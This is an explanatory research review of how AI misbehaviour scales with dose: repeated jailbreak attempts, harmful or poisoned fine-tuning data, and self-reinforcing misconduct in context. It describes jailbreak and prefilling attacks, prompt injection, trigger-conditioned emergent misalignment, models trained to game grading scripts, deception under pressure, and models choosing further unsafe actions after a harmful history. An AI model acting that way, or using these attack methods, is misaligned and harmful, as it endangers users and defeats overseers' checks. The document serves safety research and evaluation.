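Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the kind of curve depends on the strength of the attack. With plain requests, survival fell as a power of N. When they added text designed to weaken the model's refusals, an exponential factor appeared:

survival ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN)

The constant μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests have p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If the attack keeps p above some positive minimum for every request, survival must eventually fall exponentially. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports broadly the same pattern in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using two kinds of attack and two sets of requests. A stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, still followed the power law under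 attack.

Biroli attributes the exponential stretch to the small number of test requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once attacks on all the others have succeeded, the curve is that request's own exponential. Similarly, in the table of two halves, only the harder half is left after 1,000 attempts.

Biroli checked this by recalculating the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests. The curves for larger subsets became exponential after more attempts. On the 3B model with the lenient judge, the curve for the full set became exponential at about 111 attempts, and its local exponent then rose sharply from about 2 to about 100.

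Both accounts use the same mathematics, in which the curve becomes exponential once N is well above 1/p for the hardest request. They differ over whether that smallest p reflects the attack or just the choice of requests. The finite-set explanation could also produce the pattern that Halder and colleagues saw, because a strong attack raises p even for the hardest request, so the curve becomes exponential within the range of N they tested. Against a stronger model, that change might happen beyond the range.

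Biroli's explanation seems more likely for Biroli's data, but it doesn't refute Halder and colleagues. They used text optimised to defeat the model, whereas Biroli used random variations. Biroli also claims only that the reported exponential is consistent with a finite test set. Repeating Halder and colleagues' attacks on larger sets of requests would help distinguish the two explanations. If the turn moved to higher N as the set grew, the test set would be responsible. If it stayed at the same N, the attack would have a real minimum p.

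### When the judge creates the success

A judge's mistakes can also create a minimum p. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000. The reported attack success rate would be 63% after 1,000 attempts at each request and almost 100% after 10,000, because one mistake is enough to count a request as broken.

This probably affected Biroli's most dramatic curve. In a blind check of 500 answers, a human reviewer found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the strict judge. On the 20 hardest requests, which determine where the curve turns exponential, only 2 of 97 answers flagged by the lenient judge alone were harmful. The turn at 111 attempts therefore mostly reflected the lenient judge's errors. The reviewer also found harm in 3 of 96 answers that both judges had passed.

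Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, unchanged, 100 times each. With one attempt per request, both judges they used gave an attack success rate of 0%. With 100 attempts, the judge that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success gave 100%, while the one that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 50%. Some of the answers were incoherent or had nothing to do with the request.

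### What a defence changes

A defence that lowers p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, makes attacks slower. If p falls from 1% to 0.01%, the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success rises from 69 to about 6,900. That may be enough to make an attack impractical, but an attacker who can keep trying will still succeed eventually unless p is zero.

A request that fails throughout a long attack may still succeed in a longer one. When an attempt counted as a success only if both judges agreed, 43 of Biroli's 400 requests failed in all 10,000 attempts on the 7B model. A request with a 0.001% chance of success per attempt would fail that many times in a row 90% of the time, but it would fail 100,000 times in a row only 37% of the time.

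Which of two defences is better can also depend on how persistent the attacker is. Suppose that under one defence, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success on every request, while under another, the chance is 1% for half of the requests and 0.0001% for the rest. The first looks five times safer in a test with one attempt per request. But after 10,000 attempts per request, attacks will have succeeded on nearly every request under the first defence and only about half under the second. Rankings of real models can reverse in the same way. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request. Feng and colleagues saw one attack on GPT-4.1-mini overtake another at 15 attempts.

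All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who learn from their failures, because learning raises p between attempts. An attacker who learns could succeed rarely for many attempts, then much more often after finding an approach that works. This jump would come from the attacker's search, and the model's probability of showing the behaviour on any given prompt could stay the same throughout.

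*SecPO* (2026) tested a defence against attackers who adapt. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The training cut attack success roughly tenfold. The attacks that succeeded needed an average of 227 queries and cost $34.90, up from 109 queries and $5.92. These averages leave out every attack that failed, so if the attackers stopped after a fixed budget, the defence probably delayed them more than the averages suggest.

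## Is there a safe amount of harmful training data?

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation, unlike those of steering, prompting, pressure and repeated attacks, which leave the weights unchanged. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a few thousand examples of a particular task. Some of those examples may be harmful, by accident or because an attacker planted them. The dose is the share of examples that are harmful.

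Researchers have not found a share of harmful training data that is safe in general. In one experiment, GPT-4o passed standard tests after training on data that was 90% harmful, but misbehaved in a quarter of its answers when the prompt resembled that data. In another, 1% harmful data was enough to make a small model less honest.

### From narrow training to broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrowly harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts a change as emergent misalignment only if it appears outside the domain of the training data and reflects more than a loss of ability. It also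 warns that two models with the same rate of misbehaviour may misbehave in entirely different ways, so the rate alone is a crude measure of how harmful data affects a model.

Training a model on bad code can make it praise Nazis. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) suggest this happens because a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so becoming more like that character helps the model match the bad examples, but the model also picks up the character's other habits. To support this explanation, the researchers found a "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o's activations. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

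### Half the data harmful, but no harmful answers

The results that look most like a threshold come from Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in which 10% to 90% of the answers were wrong, either obviously or subtly. They then asked general questions unrelated to the training domain, and a judge model decided which answers were "evil":

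| Share of incorrect data | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, obvious errors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 22.5% |
| Finance, subtle errors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 38.9% |
| Law, obvious errors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 29.7% |
| Law, subtle errors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46.5% |
| Code, obvious errors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's health figures are identical to its finance figures, probably by mistake, so the table leaves them out.

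An ordinary sigmoid could easily produce these zeros. The published rates are consistent with only about 40 answers per model. A straight line through the log-odds for obvious finance errors at 75% and 90% predicts rates of 1.9%, 0.35% and 0.13% at the three lower shares. With 40 answers at each share, those rates would produce zeros at all three nearly 40% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 0, which can produce zeros by itself. They tested nothing between 50% and 75%, so a real threshold in the finance results could lie anywhere in that range.

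The same models responded more gradually on questions within their training domain. As the share of bad code rose from 10% to 90%, the share of coding answers that the judge rated poor or dangerous went from 3% to 5%, 10%, 29% and 49%. The original GPT-4o scored 4%. Each extra percentage point of bad data added between 0.03 and 0.06 to the log-odds of such a rating. Ouyang and colleagues describe 50% correct data as a clear threshold for both performance and alignment, but these coding results show no sign of one.

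Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct answers with either insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, and mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure. At 5%, the models still scored zero for misalignment, but the toxic persona was already more active, so the change had probably begun before the test could detect it. The results they discuss, at 5%, 25% and 75%, are too far apart to distinguish a threshold from an S-shaped curve. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, saw no evil answers even with 90% insecure code. The two studies used different tests and training data, so neither figure is a reliable limit for GPT-4o.

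### Large effects from small shares

Much less harmful data is enough to affect some models. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary instruction data and tested whether the models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. With 1% bad data, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 25% compared with the original model, and that of Llama-3.1-8B fell by 8%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports that 1–5% is enough to cause substantial dishonesty, and that reducing the share from 50% helps only marginally. If so, dishonesty rises mostly over the first few per cent of bad data and then levels off, rather than starting only above a safe amount.

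Hu and colleagues do suggest something like a threshold for deception, saying that Llama needs around 30% bad data before it shows clear misalignment. Its deception rates don't support this:

| Share of bad data | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 25.7% | 21.1% | 26.0% | 23.5% | 30.6% | 26.7% |

The figures are consistent with a test of about 180 questions, in which case the results at 0% and 30% would differ by only nine answers. Most of that difference disappears at 50%, so it could well be chance.

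There is also a theoretical reason to expect a gradual start. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) compares training on clean data with training on data that contains a small share ε of poison. After training time T, the learned parameters differ by

φ_ε(T) − φ₀(T) ≈ ε·ψ(T)

where ψ(T) gives the direction and size of the shift per unit of poison. Halving a small share therefore halves the shift, and no share is too small to have an effect. This is a result about parameters in a simplified model, however, and the behaviour of a real model could still respond abruptly to a small shift.

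### Safe on one set of questions

A dose of harmful data can appear safe because the test misses the harm. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models eight standard questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the insecure code.

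| Misaligned answers | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard questions | under 0.4% | under 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, with the Python instruction | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, standard questions | under 2.1% | under 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1, with the Python instruction | 31.2% | 43.3% |

With the Python instruction, even GPT-4o models fine-tuned on 5% insecure code misbehave, and 20% has nearly the full effect. A model trained on 90% insecure code might seem safe if it were tested only with the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment. The instruction alone doesn't cause the misbehaviour, because GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to it before fine-tuning.

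It also appears when the good and bad data are of the same kind. The researchers fine-tuned the two models on recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard version of "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. When asked how to make a quick buck, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time if the question mentioned the maritime industry and never if it didn't. Misalignment on the sea-themed questions rose with the share of poisonous recipes.

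The paper's appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to the standard questions when 10% of the training data was harmful, and that misalignment spread further into ordinary questions as that share rose. The main text, however, says that the standard questions produced no misaligned answers at any share.

In the insecure code experiment, the average misalignment rate under the Python instruction rose steadily with the share of bad data. On some individual questions, though, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share, and on others it appeared abruptly. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of the key shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap, so the rise and fall is probably real. An abrupt change between two neighbouring shares could still be a steep but smooth rise.

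### When clean data makes the effect stronger

Diluting harmful training data with clean data can make a model behave worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples. The harmful ones showed an assistant gaming the rules of a task, under a prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time when only 20% of the examples were harmful, compared with 6.7% when all of them were, which was about the same as before training. The rate barely changed under an ordinary assistant prompt.

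A harmless trait shows the effect more clearly. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, even though the share of lists written for him had fallen from 100% to under 5%.

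Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model predicts how strongly a trait should appear from two features, each of which is 1 when present and 0 when absent:

trait = w₁·task + w₂·cue

In the German experiment, the task is continuing a list and the cue is the name Michael. In the special examples, the task, the cue and the trait all equal 1, so any task weight w₁ and cue weight w₂ that add up to 1 fit the data. The model can put most of the weight on the task, and then the trait will not appear in an unrelated conversation that mentions Michael. The ordinary lists have the task without the cue or the trait, which forces w₁ to 0 and so w₂ to 1. The model then shows the trait whenever the cue appears. The safe recipes in the fish experiment may have worked similarly, by teaching the model that fish separated poisonous recipes from normal ones.

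In training sets of 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was 0% when none of the examples were special, 58.7% when 30% were, and 0% when all were. A developer who tested only the special examples would have concluded that they were harmless.

### The same percentage, different doses

The number of harmful examples matters as well as their share. Clarke and colleagues report that the German effect requires some minimum number of special examples, no matter how many ordinary ones accompany them. They also trained Gemma-3-4b on outdated bird names, which made it answer like someone from the nineteenth century when the prompt included a cue. It did so 77.3% of the time with 600 outdated names among about 20,000 examples, but only 7.7% of the time with 100 among the same total. This is the best evidence here for a threshold in the number of examples, but a smooth sigmoid curve could also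 produce these results.

The share and number of harmful examples are not enough to determine how much they affect a model, because some examples have much more effect than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence by checking how closely its effect on the weights matched the change that makes misaligned answers more likely. Then they retrained the model on selected parts of the data.

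Training on 5% of the harmful examples, about 295, produced a misalignment rate of up to 60% with one selection and only 20% with another. A random 5% had roughly the same effect as the full set. Training on 1%, or 59 examples, had little effect unless the researchers repeated the examples to keep the amount of training the same. When they did, the most influential 1% produced most of the full set's misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced almost none. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer cannot rely on a ranking made for another model.

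Clean data may sometimes dilute harm. Wang and colleagues' 5% mixtures contained 300 bad examples, about as many as the small sets used by Paulo and colleagues, but also 5,700 good ones, and GPT-4o's misalignment score stayed at zero. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The order of the examples matters too. After training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, even though about 98% of all its fine-tuning data was harmful. But this kind of repair may be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, and their Python instruction still produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time.

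### Transitions during training

A model sees more harmful data as training goes on, so researchers can also treat the number of training steps as the dose. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and look for a point where it suddenly changes. The step at which they find one depends on what they measure.

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a transition in the weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the method. It freezes the original model and trains only a small add-on in its simplest form, which can be described by a pair of vectors. For each step t, it compares one of these vectors, v, with its values five steps earlier and five steps later:

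cosine similarity of (v_{t−5} − v_t) and (v_{t+5} − v_t)

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and their similarity is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. A narrow peak therefore means that training has abruptly changed direction. Turner and colleagues reported such a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned versions of the model, along with a spike in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the current training examples push on the weights.

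Neither signal measures behaviour, and neither proved reliable when Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. Every 25 steps, they collected 50 of the model's answers to each of eight harmless questions. The similarity peaked at around step 200, but this did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. The gradient norm's only clear spike came at about the same step, and they consider it spurious. In later rounds of training, the similarity rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse.

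Rao and colleagues also tested for hysteresis by training the model on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, so the apparent hysteresis came largely from the length mismatch in the data.

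In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for the transition in behaviour instead. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and compared each checkpoint with a version trained on secure code. They defined the last safe checkpoint as the latest one at which the insecure version did not score significantly worse on alignment. Because this definition depends on statistical significance, a larger test might place the transition earlier.

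When trained on the coding task, only two of the twelve models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their runs. In the runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no misalignment until step 8 of 40 and then deteriorated sharply. By then it had learned most of the task, though it was only a fifth of the way through training. All twelve models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice, and this happened much earlier, after they had learned an average of 38.6% of the task.

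The effect of harmful data also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default and kept the share of harmful data the same, the model still learned 97.7% of the coding task but showed 76.5% less misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein also describe a study by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who divided the change in a model's behaviour into parts such as style, persona and alignment. Alignment made up only about 3% of the change and deteriorated last. A measure of how fast the whole model is changing, such as the gradient norm, may therefore peak while the change is mostly in style, before much of the misalignment appears.

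## What inside a model could turn a gradual change into a jump?

Several of the abrupt changes described so far had causes outside the model, such as an impossible target, a lenient judge or doses spaced too far apart. A model's own workings could also turn a small extra push into a large change in behaviour. The main candidates are the rule for picking tokens, the influence of an answer's first few words, feedback from the model's earlier outputs, and regions inside the network where small pushes have almost no effect.

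Only the rule for picking tokens gives an exact threshold, and random sampling removes it. The other mechanisms can make a rise very steep, and feedback can add a jump partway up. One reason is that an ordinary network's logits depend continuously on its activations and weights, so a small enough change in either produces only a small change in the logits. Models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks are an exception, because they can switch sub-networks abruptly. An exact jump requires a step that keeps one option and discards the rest, such as writing a token.

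### Always picking the most probable token

Under greedy decoding, a single prompt can have a true threshold, because the answer switches as soon as the harmful option becomes the most probable. Greedy decoding removes noise, which is why *From Behavior to Mechanism* used it, but it also hides how close the model was to switching. Anyone who finds such a jump can check it by sampling or reading the probabilities directly. Sampling can also reveal harmful answers that greedy decoding misses, as it did for Angell and colleagues.

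Different prompts can switch at different doses, so to explain a sharp jump in an average, we must also explain why so many prompts switch at nearly the same dose.

### Early commitment

Safety training seems to act mostly on the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the original pretrained models. On harmful answers, the probabilities the two versions gave to each token differed far more for the first few tokens than for later ones. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

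Much of the models' safety depends on those openings. When the researchers made the pretrained models start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. When they instead started the safety-trained models' answers with the opening of a harmful one, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

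Early commitment does not create a threshold, though. If r is the probability that an answer opens with a refusal, then

probability of a harmful answer = r·h₁ + (1 − r)·h₂

where h₁ is the chance of harm after a refusal and h₂ the chance after any other opening. With h₁ at 2% and h₂ at 90%, lowering r from 99% to 50% raises the harmful rate from 3% to 46%. The rate is a straight-line function of r, so if r changes smoothly with dose, so does the rate. What early commitment does is make each answer all or nothing. Combined with greedy decoding, it lets a tiny change in the probability of one token turn a full refusal into a full set of instructions.

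The rise can still be very steep. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate went from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. In log-odds, the increases were 2.9, 2.4 and 0.8. The largest came first, so there is no sign of a flat stretch before the rise, although one lasting a single step would not have shown up.

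Later work suggests that this weakness comes from how developers train models and that different training can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed harmful tokens about three times as much in total as standard training did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations show more and more clearly that an answer is harmful as the answer gets longer. This signal is strong only at special tokens, such as those that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and weak at the words of the answer. A model can therefore keep writing a harmful answer even when some of its activations clearly show that the answer is harmful.

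Some researchers instead correct activations throughout the answer, which can introduce a new threshold. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested two methods that act only on tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. One moves each of these activations to a fixed target, so the correction jumps from zero to a large value at the boundary. The other avoids this jump by making the correction proportional to the activation's distance from the boundary. Both made Llama-3.3-70B substantially more honest under a malicious prompt.

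### Misbehaviour that feeds on itself

Everything a model writes becomes part of its input, so one lapse can make the next more likely. Let x be the share of the recent actions in the model's context that were misbehaviour. A simple recurrence gives the rate at the next step:

x_next = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + d + w·x)))

Here b is the log-odds of misbehaviour with a clean record and no push, d is the push in log-odds, and w is the weight of the record. The run settles where x_next equals x. If w is 4 or less, the run can settle at only one rate for each dose, and feedback just makes the curve steeper. With w at 3, for example, the curve is four times as steep at the crossover point as it would be without feedback.

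If w is above 4, some doses have two stable rates. The table shows where a run settles when b is −6 and w is 8:

| Push (d) | Starting from a clean record | Starting from a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 90% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% |
| 3 | 10% | 99% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

As the push, d, increases, a well-behaved run stays in the lower state until d reaches 3.07, then jumps. It returns only if d falls below 0.93, which is hysteresis. The jump isn't a true threshold, because the failure rate has already risen from 0.3% to about 10% or more before it happens. A test that counted rare failures carefully would detect the danger before the jump.

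Chance would also blur the jump. At a push of 3, a run tips into the bad state if more than about 21% of the actions in its context are bad. If the context holds ten actions and each has a 10% chance of being bad, three or more will be bad 7% of the time. Some runs would therefore tip early, and the average over many runs would rise more smoothly than any single run.

The recurrence also suggests an easy test, because a bad state can sustain itself only if the model misbehaves more than half the time when given an entirely bad record. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) ran a close version of this test on 17 models. Each of 100 scenarios listed three harmful actions already taken, such as buying a leaked exam paper, and offered two safe and two unsafe next steps. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe step. Only Gemini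 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in more than half of the scenarios (76%), and its rate fell to 47% when the options appeared in other orders.

This is good evidence against a self-sustaining bad state in the safest of these models, at least after three actions. It is less reassuring about the others. The tests used a temperature of 0, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's 48% means it continued the misconduct in 48 particular scenarios, and it might keep misbehaving in those.

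Adding one sentence that told the model to stay consistent with the strategy in its history raised the rate of unsafe choices to 91–98% of scenarios for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The sentence alone was not responsible, because no model exceeded 8% after three safe actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 4% with no unsafe actions in its history to 100% with one. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one and 98% after two, while GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3% after one and reached 76% after two. The rates for two of the Qwen models rose gradually. The histories contained at most three actions, which is too few to distinguish a jump from a steep rise, and the models were partly just following an instruction.

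Ordinary mistakes can lead to more mistakes without any such instruction. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long series of simple additions and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, even models with over 200 billion parameters. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that, on a multiple-choice science test, over 75% of models' wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context, though some would match by chance.

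Reasoning before answering may stop a model's earlier errors from leading to more. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate after a record full of errors. Rodríguez Salgado switched reasoning off wherever possible, so his results may overstate the effect in normal use.

### A formula for the tipping point

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derive a different kind of feedback, in which good output eventually leads to bad. They analyse a single attention head, the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens. It forms a weighted average of the words so far and writes whichever word matches that average best. In words, their formula for the number of good words before the switch is

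n* = (the prompt's bias towards good words) / (how far each new good word tips the balance towards bad ones) − (good words already in the prompt)

If the bias is 20, each good word tips the balance towards the bad word by 2, and the prompt contains three good words, the model writes seven good words and then only bad ones. A model that starts with good words can switch only if the bad word matches the good word better than the good word matches itself, which is possible because word vectors can differ in length as well as direction.

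The result is exact for this simple system, but the switch comes partly from greedy decoding, which means always picking the best-scoring word. Huo and Johnson (2026) extend the theory to many layers in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* and point out that real models also tip under greedy decoding, so random sampling can't be the only cause of tipping. This doesn't show that the change would still be abrupt with sampling.

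The theory has had some success with real models. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) used it to predict whether seven models would produce bad content immediately or after a delay, and were right in 19 of 21 cases. The models were old ones without modern safety training, such as GPT-2, and the test used only three prompts, including "Is the Earth flat?" Huo and Johnson note that the two outcomes were not equally common, so always guessing the more common one might also have scored well.

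Their dataset of real conversations is larger but harder to interpret. In 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had come to harm, the best predictor of a bad turn was the share of earlier content that was bad, with an odds ratio of 4.7, or about 1.5 in log-odds. The length of the conversation made almost no difference. If the odds ratio compares a clean record with an entirely bad one, w in the recurrence is only about 1.5, too small for two stable states, but w is larger if the records differ by less. The correlation could also arise without feedback, because some users steer every conversation towards the same dangerous subject.

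### Does behaviour recover when the push stops?

A model with fixed weights gives the same probabilities for the same text, however that text came about. So any hysteresis during use, where a behaviour persists after the push that triggered it ends, must come from what the push left in the text or in stored activations from earlier tokens.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, ran the most direct test, using wrong answers instead of dangerous ones. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then told the model to ignore this and answer from its own knowledge. The experiment covered seven models with up to 14 billion parameters and two sets of 500 questions. The table gives the average probability of the wrong answer for four of the 14 combinations:

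| | Before pressure | Under pressure | After the request to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, common misconceptions | 10% | 93% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harder questions | 8% | 96% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harder questions | 9% | 93% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B, harder questions | 9% | 92% | 75% |

By a strict standard, only two of the 14 combinations recovered after the request, but all 14 did when Shnaidman deleted the pressure from the conversation. Shnaidman calls the lasting effect hysteresis. It doesn't fully fit the sense used here, because the user's claims were still in the prompt after the request, so the pressure never fully stopped.

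Deleting messages from the history supports this reading. In five combinations with large effects, the wrong answer's probability averaged 46 percentage points above normal with the full history, 41 without the strongest message, and 28 without the medium and strong ones. It returned to normal when all the messages were removed. The effect therefore looks more like a response to the messages that remain than a state that sustains itself, although averages could hide switches on individual questions. The history also contained the model's own wrong answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from those answers feeding back into the model.

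Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, likewise found that lasting change depended on memory. He fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted a passage partway through to change the subject. When the model's input included only the last 12,000 characters, a 400-token passage permanently changed the subject in about 36% of runs. When the input included all the earlier text, the same length of passage did so in about 50% of runs, and a 1,500-token passage in 75–80%. Some of these changes are due to chance, since two runs with no inserted passage also ended on different subjects about 35% of the time.

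The evidence on steering covers a much shorter period. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, while the model processed a single token. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the intended effect unless it came late in the network, at around the 18th to 25th layer. The added vector had therefore not started a change that quickly became self-sustaining. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) looked at effects across tokens and found that brief steering at the start of an answer can affect its format long after the steering stops. It does not show whether the effect persists through the written words or through a lasting internal state. Researchers could test this by giving only the words to a copy of the model that has not been steered.

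Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that long conversations tend to settle down instead of running away. They measured how far three models' word probabilities were from GPT-4.1's at each turn, D, and fitted the line

change in D at the next turn = a + b·D

A negative b means that large deviations tend to shrink, with an equilibrium at −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B the equilibrium was 20.4, and reminders of the goal lowered it to 17.6. But a sloping straight line crosses zero only once, so this method could not have found two stable states. Noise also pushes b below zero, because a lower measurement tends to follow an unusually high one. The results show that drift didn't grow without limit over these short conversations, but there could still be a second stable state that the conversations never reached.

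A model can start to recover while it is still being steered, as Llama-3.3-70B sometimes does by restarting its answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* traces this partly to 26 internal features. Switching those features off made these repeated attempts 25% less common, which suggests that larger models have some active way of breaking a bad pattern.

### Flat regions with sharp edges

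A network's output could also barely change when its activations change slightly, then shift sharply when they change more. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They moved the last token's activations after the first layer from one prompt's values to another's in 50 small steps, and measured how much the final output changed.

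Researchers gradually blended a model's activations on one prompt with its activations on another and measured how the output changed. For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in", the output barely changed at first, then changed sharply, then levelled off. For near-synonyms such as "mist" and "dust", it changed at a steady rate. In a larger test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper with training and with model size, up to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models, the output changed at an almost steady rate. When the researchers blended activations after the seventh layer of one model, the output changed more smoothly but still jumped around the middle, so the activations could move nearly halfway to another prompt's before the output changed much.

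This could be consistent with the evidence that steering works from low strengths, because a rare harmful token could become many times more likely while the distance between outputs barely changes. Janiak and colleagues also changed an early layer, whereas most steering experiments change later ones. Their prompts were ordinary sentences, and Gemma models were an exception to the pattern.

Evidence from changing a model's weights relates more closely to dangerous behaviour. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of four safety-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and gave them 80 harmful requests. The models kept refusing until the changes reached a certain size, then complied almost every time. Peng and colleagues call the range in which the models still refuse a safety basin and compare its edge to a step. General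 ability instead declined gradually from the start. The width of the basin varied between models, but all were completely broken once the change exceeded half the size of the weights.

These steps may look sharper than they are. Peng and colleagues tested 20 points along each direction, so a rise between neighbouring points could be steep but continuous. They also used deterministic decoding and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. However, they report similar results with other measures of harm, and fluent text outside the basin, so gibberish counted as success does not fully explain the steps.

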